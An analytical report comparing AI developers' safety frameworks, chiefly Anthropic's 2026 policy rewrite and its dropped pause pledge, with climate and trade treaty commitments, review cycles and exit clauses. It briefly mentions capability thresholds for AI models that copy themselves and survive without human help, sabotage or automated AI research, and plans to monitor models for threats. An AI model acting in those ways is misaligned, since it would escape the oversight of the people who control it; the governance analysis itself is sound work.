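Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to establish a high risk. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place alone. The research institute RAND had described the highest level of security, against the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

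Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily have met them. It thought this would undermine the policy's intent and preferred to change the policy openly.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also argued that the old rule gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic may be more candid if it can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work. He also argued that the original policy was a first attempt that was bound to change a lot, and that its main purpose had been to build agreement on future regulation. His 2024 proposal for if-then commitments had suggested escape clauses for cases where less careful developers were catching up.

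Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had described the policy to them differently. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Others said people had decided where to work partly because of the pledge. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to stop. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if rivals did not, though he said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

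GovAI largely accepts Anthropic's reasoning but agrees that the company failed to correct the misunderstanding. The escape clause was public, but it was in a footnote, which does little to inform people who know only the headline promise. Employees made the misunderstanding worse by repeating that promise. Anthropic is more honest about this in its new policy, stating plainly in the opening pages that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

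GovAI's researchers began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the open change to the escape clause, which would have encouraged Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they also see a loss, because a pause by a leading developer would have been a convincing signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable while carrying on will not have the same effect.

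They also question whether Anthropic has fully acted on its own argument. If no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. It could also have promised more things that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or a minimum budget for its safety goals.

### When nobody can tell whether the condition holds

Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model is safe. Suppose there are five such competitors, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being able to prove that its safety is strong. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five can prove it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The promise would therefore probably not apply, even if all five were safe.

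If better verification through embedded evaluators raised each company's chance to 0.9, the condition would hold 59 per cent of the time. Requiring proof from any four of the five companies would raise the probability to 53 per cent without any improvement in the evidence. The climate treaties used this kind of rule. Kyoto took effect once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Had it required every country with a target to ratify, the United States could have stopped it by staying out. The drawback of such a rule for AI is that the one developer without proof may be the dangerous one.

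In reality, the five chances are unlikely to be independent. If all the companies rely on the same testing methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes it more likely that all five succeed. In the extreme case, where a single scientific advance determines whether they all succeed, that probability would be 70 per cent.

An "unless" promise fails in the opposite way. Suppose two developers each hold back unless they conclude that the other has stopped doing so, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding this in any round. The chance that both judge correctly in one round is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so the chance that their restraint lasts five rounds is 0.64⁵, or about 11 per cent. It will probably collapse even though neither developer meant to break its promise. For their restraint to have an even chance of lasting five rounds, each developer's error rate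 would have to be below 7 per cent.

Developers could reduce such errors by asking for more evidence. If each relaxed its safeguards only after two independent checks both pointed to a lapse, the error rate would fall from 20 to 4 per cent, and restraint would survive five rounds about 66 per cent of the time. OpenAI's insistence on rigorous confirmation should have a similar effect. But a company would also take longer to respond to a real lapse, which makes cheating more profitable.

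The calculation assumes that restraint never resumes after a mistake, which is too pessimistic if the developers talk to each other and can clear up a false alarm. It also assumes only two developers. Five developers watching one another would have more opportunities for error.

### Whether conditions help promises last

Supporters of conditional promises can point out that unconditional ones do not last long when they become hard to keep. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its pause pledge before it had to pause. A company that promises only what it would do regardless of its rivals has less reason to break its promises, and outsiders can plan around them. A promise may also be conditional in practice even when its text is not. Barclays explained its departure from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance by saying that most global banks had already left.

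The argument against these conditions is that they let one company's choice spread to others. GovAI feared that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did weaken theirs, but by April 2025, long before the rewrite, all three had added provisions that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic may have started the trend with its broader 2024 clause, or all four companies may have responded to the same competition.

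So far, the clauses have not prevented companies from holding back on their own. OpenAI halted part of its training in August 2026 without waiting for rivals. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

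*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks needs cooperation. Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. He left limits on the pace of AI progress to coordination among companies in democratic countries, partly because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. A further step would involve authoritarian governments.

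One proposal in the plan's second instalment nearly has the common unit that most AI promises lack. Amodei recommends a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Days are easy to compare across companies, though the companies would still have to agree on which models count and which uses are forbidden. For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own, which Amodei said the company might lengthen.

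Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models led to an uncontrollable AI, the waiting periods would delay it by only 84 days. He believes Amodei is withholding the longer wait until competitors accept it too, and argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay unconditionally. Amodei has not promised 60 days if rivals agree, so Häggström is interpreting his position, though the gap between Amodei's recommendation and his company's practice supports that interpretation.

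Amodei replies to this kind of criticism that a leading company can influence others by example. He admits that this works best for a company at the front, and that staying there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy both the safety practices and the race, which is a bad trade if the practices are inadequate. Both accounts depend on how quickly competitors copy a burdensome safeguard, but Amodei's evidence is mostly about recruitment.

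The part of a promise that does not depend on others deserves the most attention, because it is the only part that applies if they never act. For the European Union, that part was two-thirds of its full offer. For Anthropic, it is 14 days, or 16 to 23 per cent of the wait its chief executive recommends.

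## Whether regular review strengthens commitments or loosens them

Most countries have raised their climate targets at the five-year reviews, though many did so late and some by very little. In experiments, review increases what people promise more reliably than what they do. AI developers revise their safety frameworks far more often than countries revise their pledges, but no rule stops them from promising less. About three-quarters of their changes to existing commitments weakened or removed those commitments, and their own summaries often left those changes out.

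### The five-year cycle under Paris

Every five years, governments review their collective progress towards the Paris goals in a global stocktake, and about two years later they submit new pledges. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023, and pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025. Because the stocktake covers countries' combined efforts and not individual performance, a government can agree that the world is doing too little and still say that its own share is fair.

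Article 4 of the Paris Agreement states that each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last, an expectation often called the ratchet. A country may also revise its pledge between reviews "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". But nobody has the power to reject a pledge that fails to go further.

Only about a dozen of the Paris Agreement's 195 parties submitted a pledge by the deadline of 10 February 2025. One of them was the United States, whose new president had already ordered its withdrawal from the agreement. By 9 November 2026, 21 months later, 163 parties had submitted a pledge.

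### Whether the targets rose

The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2021 that the more ambitious second round of pledges would lower emissions in 2030 by about 7.5 per cent compared with the first. In the third round, rich countries' targets mostly rose again. A higher percentage can still mean slower emissions cuts, because the new target is five years further away. As a rough yardstick, the last column of this table extends each 2030 target in a straight line from the base year to 2035.

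| | Base year | Cut pledged for 2030 | Cut pledged for 2035 | 2035 cut at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1990 | 55% | 66–72.5% | 62% |
| United Kingdom | 1990 | 68% | 81% | 77% |
| Japan | 2013 | 46% | 60% | 60% |
| Canada | 2005 | 40–45% | 45–50% | 48–54% |
| New Zealand | 2005 | 50% | 51–55% | 60% |

All five targets rose, but New Zealand could meet the Paris Agreement's requirement for stronger targets by adding just one percentage point in five years. The European Union and the United Kingdom went clearly beyond their earlier pace.

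A ratchet can also encourage low first pledges. Suppose a country could cut 30 tonnes in each of three rounds. If it promises 30 in the first round, it cannot raise its pledge at the next review. If it promises 10, then 20, then 30, it shows progress every time but cuts 60 tonnes in total instead of 90.

Governments can loosen a target without changing the stated percentage. In 2020 Brazil confirmed its pledge to cut emissions by 43 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030, but it had raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion. The same percentage cut allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Analysts noticed because the inventories were public, and a later government restored the stricter limit.

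The rise in targets is real but uneven, and cheaper solar and wind power may explain as much of it as the reviews do.

### What peer review changed in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the effect of review itself in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. They put 195 students at a German university into groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip, of either colour, paid each member of the group €0.05. Each player also stood to lose €20 in a catastrophe, which was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Every chip beyond 50 lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, until it reached zero at 100.

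Once a group has contributed more than 50 chips, another red chip is worth €0.45 to each player, made up of a €0.05 payment and €0.40 from the lower risk of losing €20. The chip costs its owner €1 and returns €2.25 to the group, but only €0.45 of that goes to the owner. Each player finishes with €24, including a starting fund of €19, if everyone contributes everything, but can expect only €14.50 if everyone keeps everything.

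The players chose a group target, made individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end. Grades did not affect earnings.

In every version of the game, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Reviews after the pledges or at the end significantly raised targets. All three kinds of review raised pledges, though the evidence for this was weaker, and none significantly raised contributions. The largest increase in contributions, 19 per cent, came with the review at the end, and it lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. If reviews had no effect, a difference that large would still occur about one time in nine. Players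 who faced a final review had no decisions left when they received their grades, so any effect must have come from knowing that they would be graded.

Players gave better grades for large pledges only when they had nothing else to judge. At the midpoint, grades depended on what players had already contributed. At the end, players who had pledged a lot received worse grades, because many had not contributed what they promised.

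That experiment ran for only one cycle, so the students could not respond to a poor grade by promising or contributing more next time, which is how review is supposed to work under Paris. An experiment from 2021 came closer by having people cooperate in two stages, the second harder than the first. Some groups began with an easy problem, which was meant to build trust through early success, but they cooperated less when the problem became harder. Pledge and review did not significantly raise cooperation on its own, although it offset the harm done by the easy start.

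### Harstad's model and a test of it

The economist Bård Harstad has a more hopeful theory of pledge and review. His model has three steps:

1. Each party proposes its own contribution.
2. The parties see all the proposals and decide whether to accept the whole set.
3. If everyone accepts, the contributions go ahead. If anyone refuses, the parties start again after a costly delay.

If A and B each know exactly how little the other will accept, each can cut its offer to that point without risk. In the model, they keep cutting until both promise only what they would have done anyway.

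But if A is unsure how patient B is, trimming its pledge becomes risky, because a patient B would rather wait than accept a poor deal. Suppose one more unit lowers A's payoff by 1 and the chance of a refusal by 2 percentage points, and a refusal would lower A's payoff by 80. The extra unit then avoids an expected loss of 1.6, so A offers it as insurance against a refusal. Harstad expects the resulting pledges to be smaller than those from a Kyoto-style negotiation, but more countries to take part.

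In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) tested a simplified version of pledge-and-review with 310 people in New Zealand, who played 20 rounds in changing pairs. Each player had 12 units to keep or contribute, and each unit contributed gave both players 0.75. Each player therefore did best individually by contributing nothing, although both would finish with 18 units if they contributed everything and only 12 if they contributed nothing.

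In three of the four versions, pledges took effect only if both players voted for them. If either refused, each player received a fallback payment. In the first of these versions, the fallback was always 12. In the second, it was 6 or 18 with equal probability, and players learned which before they pledged. In the third, they learned which only after pledging, which creates the uncertainty in Harstad's theory.

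| Rules | Average pledge | Pairs that agreed | Average contribution | Contribution predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | – | – | 2.6 | 0 |
| Vote, fallback always 12 | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 | 0–2 |
| Vote, fallback 6 or 18, known before pledging | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 | 2–5.5 |
| Vote, fallback 6 or 18, known only after pledging | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 | 9–12 |

Review helped, but for a different reason from the one in the model. Players earned about 10 per cent more in all three versions with a vote than in the version without one. But contributions were highest in the version with no uncertainty, where they also held up over all 20 rounds. In ordinary games of this kind, contributions usually decline.

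Lippert and Tremewan think the vote let cooperative players test their partner without risk. It also let them punish a partner while losing little themselves. If one player pledges 12 and the other 6, they would earn 13.5 and 19.5 respectively. If the generous player votes no, that player loses 1.5 and the other loses 7.5. Under uncertainty, players were more forgiving and more often accepted deals that hurt them, which reduced the pressure to pledge more.

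Unlike Paris, this experiment put accepted pledges into effect automatically, so nobody could break one, and let each player veto the other's offer. Harstad justifies the veto on the grounds that any country could refuse to ratify the Paris Agreement after seeing the others' pledges. That was true at the start, but countries do not ratify it again at each five-year round. Later reviews look more like Barrett and Dannenberg's grades, which raised promises without clearly raising contributions.

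AI developers are even further from Harstad's model, because each publishes its own framework when it chooses and doesn't need its rivals to accept it first.

### Why AI reviews depend on capability as well as dates

A country's emissions rarely change by more than a few per cent in a year, but an AI developer can train a model with a dangerous new ability between two scheduled reports and start using it internally at once. Reviews held only on fixed dates may therefore come too late.

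Anthropic promises to report on risk both at regular intervals and after specific events. It promises a full risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those it has already publicly analysed.

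The company's 2024 policy called for new tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of its use, or after six months of improvements to an existing model. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so a six-monthly test would come first. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), and a fourfold increase would take less than four months, so a six-monthly test would come too late.

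The drawback is that outsiders can check whether a company met a deadline, but not whether it has honestly decided that a model is "significantly more capable". Deadlines can also encourage haste. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. After finishing one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

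### How many changes developers leave out of their own accounts

A review lets a developer change its commitments as well as check them. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) measured how often a developer's own account of a revision identified what had changed. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers, seven of which had published more than one version, and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

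A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn of the change. Some accounts named the type of commitment without saying how it had changed, for example by reporting only that procedural commitments were different. Zhu classed these changes as partly announced, and calculated two rates:

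- Strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient silent revision rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Revisions that came with an account of what had changed contained 392 material changes. Developers fully announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict omission rate, which counts partly announced changes as omitted, is 64 per cent (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 30 per cent.

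| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
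| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions but not for its largest, the February 2026 rewrite. Among the changes that its account of the rewrite never identified was the end of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

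Developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 230 of those changes (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Developers also added 173 new commitments, which this figure excludes because they have no earlier version for comparison. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a framework falls to 48 per cent. These counts are crude because they give a deleted promise to stop training the same weight as a narrowed promise to consult experts.

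More troubling, by the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings but only 52 per cent of strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined its threshold for AI research as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024. It replaced this with acceleration over "historical rates", which is much harder to test, and described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

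### How far to trust these figures

Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and held the hypothesis. The other coders were all versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Two of these models re-coded a sample and agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and in which direction they went. On whether the developer had announced a change, agreement was only about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

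Most of that disagreement was about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so it affects the strict rate of 64 per cent more than the lenient rate of 30 per cent. The lenient rate is therefore more reliable. Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides a document. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the rates fell to 49 and 20 per cent.

There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether bank rules or aviation manuals would score better. Changes left out of a changelog may not have been hidden on purpose, since the people who write it may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook details. But carelessness alone would not explain why weakenings go unmentioned more often than strengthenings.

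### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research went through several of these revisions and was then crossed. Such systems could make every other danger arrive sooner. The history below comes from Anthropic's changelogs.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
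| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | A doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities, as distinct from doubled productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | A doubled rate that also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

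On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published its rewritten policy, which no longer used that threshold. In its first risk report under the new policy, the company argued that the danger from automated research was very low. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not find that conclusion adequately supported.

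The April and July changes both made the threshold harder to reach. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, so a company could pass a productivity test well before a progress test. Under the July text, AI could double the rate of progress compared with what it would have been and still not meet the threshold. This would happen if progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI's help and AI restored it to the old pace, because progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The current text also compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without that help, rather than with a baseline of fixed years. Only Anthropic has the data for either comparison.

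The threshold is easy to cross in one respect, because an expected doubling is enough. Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 declared the threshold met based on what the company expected from future models. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. The third version dropped a statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. That version did not name the future models or say how much acceleration the company expected, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

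The policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything at this point, since the company had removed its pause pledge in February. It required the company to carry out these plans:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including from its own staff and models
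- test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish risk reports on this work, with at least one outside review

Anthropic had already done some of this. It launched the security projects by April 2026, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, it met its goal of finding ways around its safeguards. The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter, but they do not bind Anthropic. They call for a strong argument that even a company's own chief executive could not use its models to help cause a catastrophe.

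Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported on 30 November Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which the policy did not call for. Crossing the threshold may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, but METR's findings and the year's security incidents also put pressure on the company.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

Developers revise frameworks partly because the early ones contained mistakes. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, required stronger safeguards for any model that showed an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The company later judged that this ability, at the level specified, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. A rule that commitments can only be tightened would have prevented this correction.

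The first thing to check when a developer changes a pledge is its reason. The change is a correction if it rests on new evidence about the danger or about how well a safeguard works, and a retreat if it rests on the burden of keeping the promise. Evidence published before the revision is more convincing than reasons that first appear alongside it. Another useful check is whether the developer replaced what it removed with something that protects people equally well.

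Timing also helps distinguish retreats from honest revisions, but less than it seems to. Suppose a policy is in place for two years before the company first has to apply it. If honest revisions were spread evenly over that time, only about 2 per cent would fall in the last two weeks. If half of all retreats fall in those two weeks, a retreat is about 25 times as likely as an honest revision to happen then. But companies also learn most when they first have to apply a rule. If a quarter of honest revisions come in the last two weeks for that reason, the ratio drops from 25 to 2. It is therefore suspicious that Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before having to apply it, but this is far from proof of a retreat.

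The direction of changes has a similar weakness as evidence of bad faith. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a promise, at least nine out of ten changes would loosen it by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. But developers who wrote cautious first drafts would have more to loosen than to tighten, even if they acted in good faith.

| Change | Main evidence | More likely |
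|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three | It admitted the missed date and explained why rushed tests were worse, but gained a looser rule | Correction |
| Google DeepMind drops "2x" from its research threshold | Its announcement described the levels as sharpened, though the new wording is vaguer | Retreat |
| Anthropic redefines its research threshold in April and July 2026 | It marked every edit, and later declared the harder threshold met | Correction |
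| Anthropic removes its pause pledge | It gave its reasons openly, but a central one was what competitors were doing | Retreat |

The third judgement is the least certain. By November, declaring the threshold met had much milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy, so its candour is weak evidence that it would have made the same declaration if a pause had followed.

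Calling a change a retreat or a correction does not settle whether it was right, because a retreat can be wise and a justified correction can break a promise to people who relied on the old text.

Developers could make these judgements easier by stating in advance which findings would lead them to loosen a commitment and which to tighten it. They could also ask an outsider to assess each revision. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer only has to check whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether a change to the policy was justified.

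## How easily a commitment can be left or suspended

A country must give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement, and only the United States has left. Anthropic can loosen its safety policy on the day it publishes the change, and OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to explain some changes after making them. Parties are more willing to join and to promise more when leaving is easy, but others can then rely less on their promises. A notice period that applied only when a developer weakened a commitment would probably suit AI, although neither company has adopted one.

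### Four ways out

| Way out | What the party does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal withdrawal | Leaves the whole commitment by an agreed procedure | Canada left the Kyoto Protocol |
| Temporary escape | Stays in but suspends a duty in defined circumstances | OpenAI may lower a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones |
| Amendment | Changes the terms | Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 |
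| Quiet lapse | Stops keeping the commitment without announcing it | Companies stopped reporting on their 2020 emission targets |

An exit clause states how a party may leave or suspend a commitment and how much notice it must give. It can govern the first three ways out, but only outside monitoring can reveal that a party has quietly let its commitment lapse.

A company can amend its own pledge much more easily than countries can amend a treaty. Kyoto's second set of targets needed acceptance by 144 parties, whereas an AI developer is the only party to its safety framework. It never has to withdraw, because it can rewrite any part it no longer wants to keep.

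An amendment can differ very little from a quiet lapse. Anthropic had committed to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It recorded in a single sentence of its March 2025 changelog that it had dropped this commitment, and explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. Without that sentence, a reader would have had to compare two versions of the policy to notice the change.

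### What treaty scholars have found

States leave treaties fairly often. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the lawyer Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Some were routine, as when a state left an old labour convention after joining a newer one. Helfer argued that exit clauses work as insurance, because a government that can leave if a treaty turns out badly is more willing to join and to accept demanding obligations. The same clause makes that government's promise worth less to the other members, since the government may leave when they need it to stay.

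The political scientist Barbara Koremenos cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. In the 1960s, several countries, including Italy and West Germany, were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently. The negotiators therefore set an initial term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to continue. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied escape clauses in trade agreements, which let a government temporarily restore tariffs when imports suddenly hurt a domestic industry. In their 2001 model, using an escape clause should carry a penalty, but not too large a one. Suppose a government gains 2 a year from an agreement in nine years out of ten, but would lose 30 by keeping it in the tenth, when there is a domestic crisis. On average it would lose 1.2 a year (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30), so it stays out. If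 it can suspend its promise in the crisis year and lose only 5, it gains 1.3 a year on average and joins.

The penalty for using the escape has to fall within a range. A government that could gain an extra 1 by breaking its promise in an ordinary year would use the escape every year if the penalty were less than 1. It would not join at all if the penalty were more than 18.

In 2008, Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested whether countries commit more readily to World Trade Organization rules when they can legally suspend their commitments. Countries with anti-dumping laws, which give them a legal way to raise tariffs again, were more likely to join, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower ones. Countries that already planned to open their markets may have passed such laws first. Kucik and Reinhardt tried to correct for this statistically, but no such correction can fully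 rule it out.

A notice period can limit the harm that easy exit does. In the earlier two-party example, A gains by dropping out because B holds back for one more round before it reacts. If A has to announce its departure a round ahead, B can stop holding back in the same round A leaves. A then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had by staying, so it has no reason to leave. But this works only if A keeps its promise until the notice runs out.

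### Canada's exit from Kyoto

Article 27 of the Kyoto Protocol let a country withdraw on one year's notice, without giving a reason, once the protocol had bound it for three years. Canada announced its withdrawal on 12 December 2011 and notified the United Nations three days later. Its membership ended on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the first commitment period, so it never faced the penalty for missing its emissions target.

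Canada's Kyoto target allowed it to emit about 558 million tonnes a year on average. It emitted about 690 million tonnes in 2009. At that rate, it would have exceeded its five-year limit by 660 million tonnes. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion, or roughly C$21 for each excess tonne.

Staying in would probably have cost far less. By 2012 surplus emission units sold for under €0.50 each, so 660 million of them would have cost less than €330 million at that price. Buying that many would have raised the price, though they amounted to only about 6 per cent of the former Eastern Bloc's surplus. The government could not have known in 2011 how far the price would fall, and voters might have objected to paying Russia or Ukraine for units that cut no emissions. Even so, the episode suggests that a government may leave over a cost it has overestimated.

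Daniel Turp, a law professor and former member of parliament, challenged Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in court. He argued that it violated a 2007 act that required the government to plan for meeting its Kyoto target. The Federal Court dismissed his case in July 2012, ruling that the government had the power to leave a treaty and that the act had not taken it away. Parliament had repealed the act a few weeks earlier.

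### The American withdrawals from Paris

The Paris Agreement has the same exit terms as Kyoto, a three-year wait and then a year's notice. The United States has used them twice.

| | First withdrawal | Second withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump announces it | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| The United Nations receives notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Withdrawal takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
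| The country rejoins | 19 February 2021 | – |

The three-year wait before a country could give notice shortened the first US absence from the Paris Agreement. The Trump administration gave notice on the first day it could, and the country was out for 107 days before President Biden brought it back. Without the initial wait, it could have left in June 2018 after a year's notice and been out for about 32 months.

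These rules kept the United States in the Paris Agreement but did not make it carry the agreement out. When Trump announced the first withdrawal, he said the country would stop implementing the agreement that day. The notice period therefore did more to preserve the agreement's membership and the chance of an easy return than to protect emission cuts.

On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty that underlies both Kyoto and Paris. It too requires a year's notice, so the United States cannot leave before January 2027. Rejoining Paris, which took Biden only 30 days, would then be harder, because only members of the convention can join. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

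### Whether others followed

No other country left Kyoto after Canada did, despite the usual fear that one departure will set off others. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit terms of arms and environmental treaties and found that no country besides the United States had left Paris.

The survey also covers the two treaties that protect the ozone layer, which have almost the same exit terms as Paris, with a wait of four years instead of three. None of their nearly 200 members has ever left, so exit terms alone do not explain why countries leave. Domestic politics and the cost of keeping the promise probably matter more.

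Countries can also follow a departing member's example without formally withdrawing. Japan and Russia refused new Kyoto targets, but both had announced this in 2010, before Canada withdrew. New Zealand refused in 2012, after Canada announced its withdrawal, but the timing does not show that Canada influenced the decision. Under Paris, a government that has lost interest can stay in and promise very little, and a count of withdrawals would miss such cases.

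The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within about two months. Requiring a year's notice would have prevented such quick departures. But the banks faced the same political pressure at the same time, so they might all have left even without copying one another.

Some agreements end for everyone when one member leaves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was to end two years after any member gave notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936.

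### How AI developers change their frameworks

Anthropic has loosened its notice rule. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to publish any new version before the changes took effect. The current policy lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect. None of the policy's changelog entries mentions this difference, although the entry for the February 2026 rewrite refers readers to a separate announcement. Anthropic published that rewrite on 24 February, and it took effect the same day.

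OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for a review at least once a year but sets no notice period. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under new laws. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

| Document | Who decides on changes | When the public learns of them |
|---|---|---|
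| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Before they take effect |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | The same | On or before the day they take effect |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group; the board can reverse a decision | No time set |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | The company, which presents material changes to two boards | Within 30 days of the update |

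In the versions they published in February 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta also said they expected to make revisions, but they set no notice period. None of these rules gives outsiders much time to object before a promise changes.

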